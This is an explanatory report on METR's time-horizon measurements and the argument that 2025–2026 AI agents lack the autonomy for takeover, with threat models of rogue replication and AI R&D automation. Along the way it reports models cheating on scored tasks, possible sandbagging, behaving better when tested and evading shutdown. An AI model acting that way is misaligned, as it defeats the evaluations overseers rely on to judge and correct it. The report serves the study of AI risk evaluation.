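# Task horizons, agent unreliability and the case that current AI models lack dangerous autonomy

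## What is the argument, and who makes it?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Part of the field deals with misuse, where a person uses an AI system to do harm. Another part deals with loss of control, where AI systems act on their own and people can no longer stop or correct them. In the worst case, which researchers call AI takeover, such systems would take power from the world's governments and might kill a great many people.

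Some researchers who take the possibility of an AI takeover seriously have concluded that the models of 2025 and 2026 could not carry one out, mainly because they lack autonomy. A takeover, or preparing for one, would be a long project with many dependent parts, and these researchers have found that current systems are much better at short tasks than at long ones. The most detailed statements of this view come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, often before release and with the developer's cooperation.

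### Terms and premises

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. To do anything else, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with these tools. The model chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a file, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This may repeat hundreds of times before the model submits its work. A threat model describes how an AI system's capabilities could lead to a catastrophe. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. This length is a measure of the task's difficulty, and an agent usually completes a two-hour task in far less than two hours.

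The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Certain catastrophes would require an AI system to act coherently towards a goal through work that would take a person days or longer.
2. Current models fail at most tasks of that length.
3. Their errors accumulate, so a long chain of actions that must each go right will probably break somewhere.
4. Therefore current models cannot cause these catastrophes by themselves.

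The first premise covers only some catastrophes. A person who wants a model's help with a weapon supplies the persistence himself and may need only short answers, so the argument is no reason to worry less about misuse, which METR left out of the assessments described below. The second premise is an observation about tasks that people have set for agents. The third is a theory of why agents fail at those tasks, and the argument depends on it because evaluators have had few very long tasks to set. If failure did not become more likely with length, one could infer little about a two-month project from an agent's poor performance on a twenty-hour task.

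The conclusion also applies only to current models. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and an assessment of one model has to hold until somebody assesses the next. Anyone acting on the argument therefore has to allow for progress between assessments.

### Inability as a kind of safety case

This is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. The term belongs to the literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries wrote safety cases long before AI researchers took up the idea. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen sorted the arguments a developer might make into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a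 catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it could do harm but is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. They expected developers to rely on inability first and to need the other arguments as models grew stronger.

Later that year the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. A developer who follows the template lists the ways a model could create serious cyber risk, derives test tasks from each, and runs the model on them. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that it does not pose the risk. METR's assessments are similar, but they rely mostly on one general measure, the time horizon, instead of separate test tasks for each risk.

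METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) divides its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. A developer making an inability argument claims that the system lacks the means, but a developer could also argue that it lacks the motive, because it behaves well, or the opportunity, because of safeguards. OpenAI's safety documentation for its GPT-5.6 models relies on safeguards. OpenAI describes classifiers that watch a model's internal activity and can interrupt an unsafe answer, and automated systems that look for worrying patterns across conversations. It also says that severe harm "requires a chain of successful steps", which is close to the third premise above. In OpenAI's case the obstacles along that chain are the company's defences, whereas in an inability argument they are the model's own mistakes.

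Arguments from inability appeal to evaluators because they don't require knowing what a model is inclined to do. Inclinations are hard to test, whereas a real lack of skill persists after the test ends. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December 2025 to February 2026 notes that AI systems typically recognise when they are being tested and behave better during tests.

An evaluator has to know that a model really lacks a capability, because the model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When METR assessed GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, it introduced a checklist of assurances for the developer to give. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for that summer says that the answers and an automated review of the model's reasoning raised METR's confidence in the results. In its next assessment, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR again relied on OpenAI's statements that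 nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR did not verify these statements independently. It also examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging.

METR also doubted a sophisticated deception partly because the model was too unreliable to manage one. This reasoning is slightly circular, since a model able to fake unreliability would get the same low scores. To avoid the circularity, METR relied on experience with earlier models, which this model could not have influenced, and it conceded that its evidence on the point was weak. So even an inability argument depends a little on the other kinds of argument, because it requires some trust in the developer and some confidence that monitors would catch a model that was hiding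 its skill.

### The argument at its strongest

METR's November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the most careful version of the argument, because METR wrote out each step from measurement to conclusion. METR considered two threat models. In the first, AI R&D automation, AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or otherwise set off a rapid explosion of AI capability. In the second, rogue replication, AI systems can acquire the resources they need to run independently of people, keep those resources, and evade shutdown. METR treats both as precursors that would make a takeover considerably more plausible. It reasoned that if AI systems can do neither, the overall risk of takeover is probably low, although other paths may exist.

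METR had already applied this reasoning to GPT-5, for which it measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It judged that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to reach either precursor without a dramatic break in the trend or a risky change in the model's design or in the access people gave it. By "incremental" it meant a gain no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. METR came to dislike that definition because it set a limit on capability gains, when the question was how fast capability would grow. In November METR switched to calendar time and asked what six more months of development might produce.

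METR first measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizons. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, in line with the existing trend. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times in five, was only about 30 minutes. METR also gave the model two projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game built to a specification. The final version and an early one together made five attempts at each project. All ten failed, though one stargazing attempt got noticeably further than GPT-5 had.

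METR then projected the trend forward, deliberately erring on the high side. It resampled its data many times to get a range of starting horizons and growth rates for OpenAI's models. It moved the starting point back 60 days, because OpenAI might have been using similarly capable models internally before the release. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which only one sample in forty exceeds. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes. Other reasonable methods would give different answers, so METR adopted a looser ceiling of 20 hours, more than seven times the horizon it had measured.

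Finally, METR compared that ceiling with what each threat model would require. It said 20 hours was still too low for either to become dangerous, but the assessment did not specify what horizon would be high enough.

For AI R&D automation, the argument is that the time people spend supervising agents limits the speed-up. If a person has to spend a fraction *f* of the original working time checking and correcting an agent's output, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*f*. METR thought that, at least in some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding an agent's code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. A tenfold speed-up would therefore need agents that do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would fall well short of this, since it would still fail about half the time at 20-hour tasks, and METR expected its 80% horizon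 to be about a quarter as long.

An agent attempting rogue replication would have to fund and hide itself while law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams worked against it. METR expected this to require much more robust performance, at much more complex operations, than its tests did. It also assumed that tests overstate agents' real-world abilities even without opponents. Agents that could solve hard, hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treated the task horizon as a rough upper bound on what agents could do in the real world.

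It concluded that agents on the existing trend were unlikely to speed up AI R&D tenfold within six months and very unlikely to manage rogue replication, so the takeover risk from OpenAI's on-trend agents over that period was very low. Scoring choices made little difference to this conclusion. METR had marked 14 runs as failures because the model had cheated. When METR counted successful cheating as legitimate and dropped seven tasks it considered faulty, the horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, and even the top of the confidence interval, 17.4 hours, was under the 20-hour ceiling.

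METR acknowledged gaps in its verdict. It did not rule out that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. It also left out general sabotage by AI systems inside the companies that build them, because it had found the boundaries of that threat hard to define. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication, although METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of their review.

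### What changed in 2026

The six months ended in the spring of 2026, and METR has conceded more in its verdicts since then. By then METR had also begun to assess whole companies at intervals instead of single models at release. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November describes this plan, which the GPT-5 work inspired. The first such assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report*, covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though each could withdraw beforehand without explanation.

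METR assessed whether those agents could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

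This does not contradict the November 2025 verdict, because agents inside an AI company already run on its computers, and starting an operation there is easier than supporting themselves outside the company. But the claim had narrowed from agents being unable to start such an operation to their being unable to sustain one against resistance.

The explanation for the inability also changed. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program or looking for security flaws. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. By the spring of 2026, the second premise in its simple form was therefore no longer true for one large class of work. METR still thought the agents lacked these particular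 skills, which a rogue operation would need.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows a different problem with the argument. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold, and the model's measured horizon depended almost entirely on how the cheating was scored. METR (2026) obtained about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and considered neither figure robust. It therefore could not use a measured horizon to set a ceiling and base its verdict on that ceiling, as it had seven months earlier. Instead, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

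METR inferred from this that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. This inference is weaker than November's. It relies on a comparison with other leading models, so it is reassuring only to the extent that those models are known to be safe. It also rules out less, because AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

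In June, METR still held that limited capability did more than alignment (whether a model's aims match what its developers intend) to prevent current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. It expected alignment to matter more as capabilities improved. It was now also reassured that the model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported them. But a future model that misbehaved much less might worry METR more, because that model could have learned to evade detection.

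The most recent assessments, from November 2026, concern AI research itself. METR studied Anthropic's internal work for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish understood METR to have concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI similarly reports that agents in its own research complete nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four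 hours, and that humans remain central to the work.

These findings preserve the claim of limited autonomy but make it less reassuring, because research sped up anyway. Anthropic treats two years of progress in one as a threshold that calls for stronger precautions. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached that threshold. After the METR study, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said the evidence showed that Anthropic had probably already crossed it, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A doubling of overall progress is different from the tenfold speed-up of researchers in METR's 2025 threat model. On researcher speed-up, The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model estimate they are about 12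 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people judge their own speed-up poorly. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI tools were making them faster when the tools were slowing them down. Still, if people can approach the conditions in this threat model while remaining in charge, the first premise looks doubtful for it.

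Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that the models fall short in judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

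### Which premises can be tested

Evaluators can test the second premise directly by giving agents longer and more varied tasks and counting the failures. If the third premise is right, success should fall with task length as it would if errors accumulated, and agents should seldom notice and repair their own mistakes. METR also assumed that agents do better in tests than in real work. This is not one of the numbered premises, but METR's verdicts depended on it, and researchers can check it by comparing test scores with results in real work. The allowance for progress was a forecast for a stated date, so later measurements can confirm or refute it.

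The first premise is the hardest to test because nobody can stage a catastrophe to see how much autonomy it takes. The closest evidence comes from tests of the individual steps in a threat model, and from incidents in which agents have gone beyond what people permitted.

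## How is a time horizon measured, and what does it mean?

METR's verdicts compared a model's 50% time horizon with the autonomy that a catastrophe would require. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this number to compare models of very different strength. Models soon score close to the maximum on most tests, and when researchers write a harder one, nobody can say how the new scores relate to the old. Human working time offers a common scale, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One graph can then include both GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and models that write whole programs.

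### The tasks and the people who timed them

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. The 66 shortest are single decisions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Kwa and colleagues wrote these and called them Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). Another 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems that take between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven came from RE-Bench and are machine learning research problems meant to take an expert eight hours. A typical nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A typical eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. A program scores every task, and the instructions assume little knowledge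 of any larger project.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called the new version TH1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Still longer tasks were added in November 2026.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays people to do it. The contractors in the original study were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person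 needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. The researchers preferred the geometric mean because people's times on the same task tend to differ by multiples, and because it predicted the models' success better. The ordinary average would have made the task lengths about 25% longer.

Failed human attempts do not count towards a task's length. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures partly because many had causes that do not apply to models: people lacked the right expertise, got bored, or gave up because the pay scheme made it more profitable to move on to another task. But the successful attempts at a hard task come disproportionately from people who found it easy, so leaving out the rest makes hard tasks look shorter than they are and understates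 the models' horizons. Measured the same way, the contractors themselves have a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, which METR considers artificially low for the same reasons. Still, this result means that a model with an eight-hour horizon is not simply equivalent to a person who has eight hours.

METR has no usable human times for some tasks, so it relies on experts' estimates of their length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that 29% of the task lengths in TH1.1 are such estimates. Human times are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most to the inability argument. METR has them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

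Alexander Barry's analysis of the method for METR (2026) compared estimates of task length with measured times where both existed. He found that four in five estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and four in five individual human attempts were within a factor of three. Because the data are this noisy, the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

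### From agent runs to a horizon

To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold and makes adjustments using a separate set of practice tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the suite, within limits on time and the amount of text it may process. The original study used about eight runs per task. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, METR bases the pass mark on human performance.

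An agent's performance also depends on how much effort people put into its scaffold. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time on each of two models and little on the others, and they described their results as a reasonable lower bound. For someone arguing that a model is incapable, an underestimate is more worrying than an overestimate.

METR then looks for cheating, such as an agent tampering with the scoring instead of doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, which several people review to decide whether to change the score. For most models this affects a handful of runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception, and its horizon depended almost entirely on these decisions.

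What remains is a list of successes and failures on tasks of known length. METR fits a logistic curve to it, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human task time and *h* is the 50% horizon. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when the chance is 50% and about 1.39 when it is 80%. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds by *b*, so the larger *b* is, the more steeply the chance of success falls with length. METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which makes its slope about 1.44 times as large and changes nothing else.

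METR fits *h* and *b* separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. Many HCAST tasks are variations on one another, so METR gives each task in a family of *n* similar tasks a weight of 1/√*n*. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

METR estimates the margin of error by refitting the curve many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. The resulting ranges are wide because few tasks are close in length to a leading model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 blog post, reports that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving.

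This procedure does not explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats the logistic curve as a convenient description, not an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down. The rival model in Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) does give such an account, since it assumes a constant chance of error per unit of human time. A measured horizon is therefore evidence that agents fail at long tasks, but not that accumulating errors are the reason.

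### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) on the original suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures determine the whole curve. They differ by a factor of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. Over those doublings the log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to 0, so *b* is 1.39 divided by 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling.

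A 40-hour task is 3.05 doublings longer than the 50% horizon. The log-odds there are −0.41 × 3.05, or about −1.24, which is a success rate of 22%. The same calculation gives the other values:

| Human task time | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 20 hours | 30% |
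| 40 hours | 22% |
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 11% |

The curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. A model still has a better than one-in-five chance of completing a task more than eight times as long as its horizon, so "beyond its horizon" does not mean "impossible". But the last two rows are extrapolations, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

The 99% figure, about seven seconds, is even less reliable. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, explained in a post for METR (2026) that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit its top, middle and bottom separately, so results at one end change the estimate at the other. Barry's analysis for METR shows this effect in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. When he changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50%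 horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Occasional failures on these easy tasks had flattened the original curve, which lowered the 80% horizon and raised the 50% horizon.

Opus 4.5's slope also came from a fit with a known mistake. Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty that favoured gentler slopes, which generally lowered the 80% horizons. A steeper curve would put the 99% point well above seven seconds. Results on very short tasks also suggest that it is higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much weaker model, had an average success rate that rounds to 100% on the SWAA tasks, which take up to 30 seconds.

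Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon properly, which is more than TH1.1 has in total. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be well below 1%. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR's data therefore provide very little evidence about how often agents make rare mistakes in routine work, which matters when assessing a plan that a single mistake would ruin.

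The 50% figure is better supported but still rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa writes that he does not know whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### What the number does not mean

An agent's time horizon is different from its running time. Agents finish tasks faster than people do, and METR says this is largely because they take fewer actions. They look up less information and often write a program in one go. An agent may also run for days without making progress, so running time alone is a poor measure of ability.

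The human in the definition has little context, and is more like a new hire or a freelance contractor than an employee who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repair jobs from METR's own code, and they took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. The models tested in early 2025 never completed it in about 30 attempts. Across all the jobs, the models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore be unable to do what an experienced employee does in a day. In the rogue replication scenario, though, the agent would also be in unfamiliar surroundings, so comparing it with a low-context human may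 be fairer.

METR defines a long task as a coherent piece of work that is hard to divide, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people, or many copies of a model, could divide them up. This distinction matters to the first premise of the inability argument, that some catastrophes require long and coherent work. If an attacker can split a month-long project into independent one-hour tasks, a model with a one-hour horizon may be able to do much of it.

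The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of a given length, and on any one task a model's runs usually all succeed or all fail. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 (with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes) succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the TH1.1 data. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, whereas METR's kind of curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

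Repeated attempts help less than the curve suggests. Five independent attempts, each with a 22% chance of success, would succeed at least once 71% of the time, but an agent that has failed a 40-hour task once will probably fail it again. A model can also do some tasks near or beyond its horizon reliably. To rule out a particular threat, an evaluator therefore needs to know whether the model can reliably do the task involved, which can't be determined from the horizon alone.

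### Does human time measure difficulty?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, two prominent critics of the direction AI has taken, objected to the measure soon after it appeared. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, they praised METR's tasks and the care behind them but thought the graph's vertical axis made little sense, because the time a person needs for a task depends on many things besides its difficulty. Counting words takes longer when the passage is longer or the script has unfamiliar word breaks. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for years. They considered GPT-4's position at four minutes arbitrary, because one could probably assemble one set of questions that take people 30 seconds on average and another that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each set right.

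METR accepts part of this. In a post for METR, Kwa writes that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models interpret images poorly. In a set of freelance programming jobs that OpenAI studied, a job's price should have reflected the hours it required, but it did not predict whether a model would succeed, and Kwa does not know why. The word-counting example also fails under METR's rule about divisible work, since a long passage can be split into short ones.

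Within METR's own suite, however, human time does predict success. Kwa and colleagues found that it accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates. Nguyen and Fithian tested the relationship independently by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results and comparing it with the human time. The two matched well overall, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models than shorter ones. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore meant much less progress than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian warn that for tasks longer than those in the suite, there could be another range where difficulty hardly increases with human time, or one where it increases unusually fast.

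The update from the original suite to TH1.1 gives some idea of how arbitrary the level is. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because of the new mix of tasks and chance variation between runs. These changes are far smaller than the fortyfold difference in Marcus and Davis's example, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so an independent suite could have changed the estimates more.

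Kwa's main defence is that the rate of growth matters more than any single horizon. If every horizon were too high by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. In the original paper's example, halving all the horizons delays the date when AI can do month-long tasks by about seven months, while doubling the doubling time delays it by almost five years. This is a good answer to doubts about the forecast, but it is less helpful for METR's safety verdicts, because an error in the horizons directly affects a ceiling such as the 20 hours of November 2025.

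Marcus and Davis also found it strange to combine a duration with a 50% success rate, and called it absurd to conclude that a model can do everything a person can do in the same time. METR agrees that the number does not mean this. It does not use a much higher success rate because the task suite cannot measure horizons at that level. It also publishes 80% horizons, which in the original study were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but there is no direct test of this. Kwa also warns against delegating everything below a model's 50% horizon, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

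### Are the tasks and the people representative?

Nathan Witkin makes a harsher critique in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the method is too flawed for anyone to infer much from its results about AI's future effects. Much of his argument concerns the data on how long the tasks took humans. By his count, there were only about three successful human attempts per task, and METR had found most of the contractors through its employees' professional contacts. It also paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly.

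Kwa agrees that the human attempts are few but thinks there are enough for the purpose. METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, and adding random errors to the human times barely changed the trend. That test doesn't cover errors that all run in the same direction. Kwa reports a colleague's concern that METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 if it has consistently misjudged its long tasks, most of which have no human times. He also accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors.

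The effect of the pay is less clear than Witkin suggests. By his own account, the fastest person to complete a task earned a bonus worth as much as the average attempt, which discourages working slowly. Kwa and colleagues also noticed the opposite problem, with people guessing or giving up early. If the contractors were still too slow, the task lengths and the models' horizons are both too high. That would be a serious flaw in a forecast of rapid progress, but it would strengthen a finding that models are incapable.

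Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of the HCAST task families he could identify in the original suite had public solutions, which may have been in the models' training data. In March 2026 METR repeated its analysis without the tasks it counts as public, about 15% of TH1.1. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but that of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by about 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from removing a handful of RE-Bench problems on which it had scored highly. Anthropic said it had not trained on those problems, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate.

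Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, based on METR's own description of them. A program scores every task, none involves other people or agents, and few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated all but the shortest tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes on its own. On the messier half, no model in the original results succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline finding.

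That figure exaggerates the effect of messiness, because messier tasks also tend to be longer. After allowing for length, Kwa and colleagues found that each additional sign of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Models had improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. Progress is therefore not confined to tidy problems, at least within the range of messiness that METR could test. That range is narrow. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

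## How long are the tasks that current models can complete?

The best models that METR measured in the first half of 2026 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day and a half or longer. METR's margin of error is very wide, and its tasks were too short to show the limits of the newest models. Models can reliably complete only much shorter tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, should succeed four times in five on tasks that would take a skilled person a little over an hour.

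### The measured values

The table lists METR's estimates for some of the leading models since August 2025. In March 2026 METR corrected the software mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The last column marks the estimates it published before that correction.

| Model and date | Task suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | Predates the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
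| GPT-5 (August 2025) | original | 2 h 17 min | – | 25 min | yes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | original | 2 h 42 min | 75 min to 5 h 50 min | about 30 min | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | original | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 27 min | yes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | TH1.1 | about 6 h | – | – | no |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | TH1.1 | 11 h 59 min | 5 h to 66 h | about 1 h 10 min | no |
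| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (May 2026) | TH1.1 | at least 16 h | – | – | no |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | TH1.1 | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h, depending on how METR scores cheating | – | – | no |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 and puts the model's 50% horizon at twice that of GPT-5.2. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 follows from adjusted figures in Alexander Barry's analysis for METR.

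The rows are not directly comparable, because METR changed both its tasks and its software between measurements. When METR (2026) remeasured older models on TH1.1 in January, the horizon of Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes, while that of GPT-5 rose by a much larger percentage. Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5 on the original suite, but only one and a half times as much on the new one. The March correction then lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It reduced the figure for Opus 4.6 from the 14 hours 30 minutes first listed on METR's page to just under 12 hours, though the model's 80% horizon rose slightly, from 1 hour 3 minutes to about 1 hour 10 minutes.

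METR also warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. A measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR may publish it much later. The value for Mythos Preview comes from an early version of the model. Arguments about "current" models that rely on these numbers are therefore based on somewhat older models.

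### What the models can do reliably

The 80% horizon is a better guide than the 50% horizon to what one could leave to an agent without checking, and by this measure progress in late 2025 looks slow. GPT-5 set a record of 25 minutes in August 2025. The previous best was 20 minutes, shared by o3 and Claude 4 Opus, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. By November, the best 50% horizon had more than doubled, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes. Opus 4.5, which set that record, completed more long tasks, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer than GPT-5's, so it was not much more dependable on short ones.

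Opus 4.6 did better on both measures. The curve determined by its two horizons gives a success rate of 81% on tasks that would take a person one hour, 56% on eight-hour tasks and 42% on 20-hour tasks. Extending the curve past the longest tasks in the suite suggests that the model might complete about 33% of 40-hour tasks, which would take a person a full working week.

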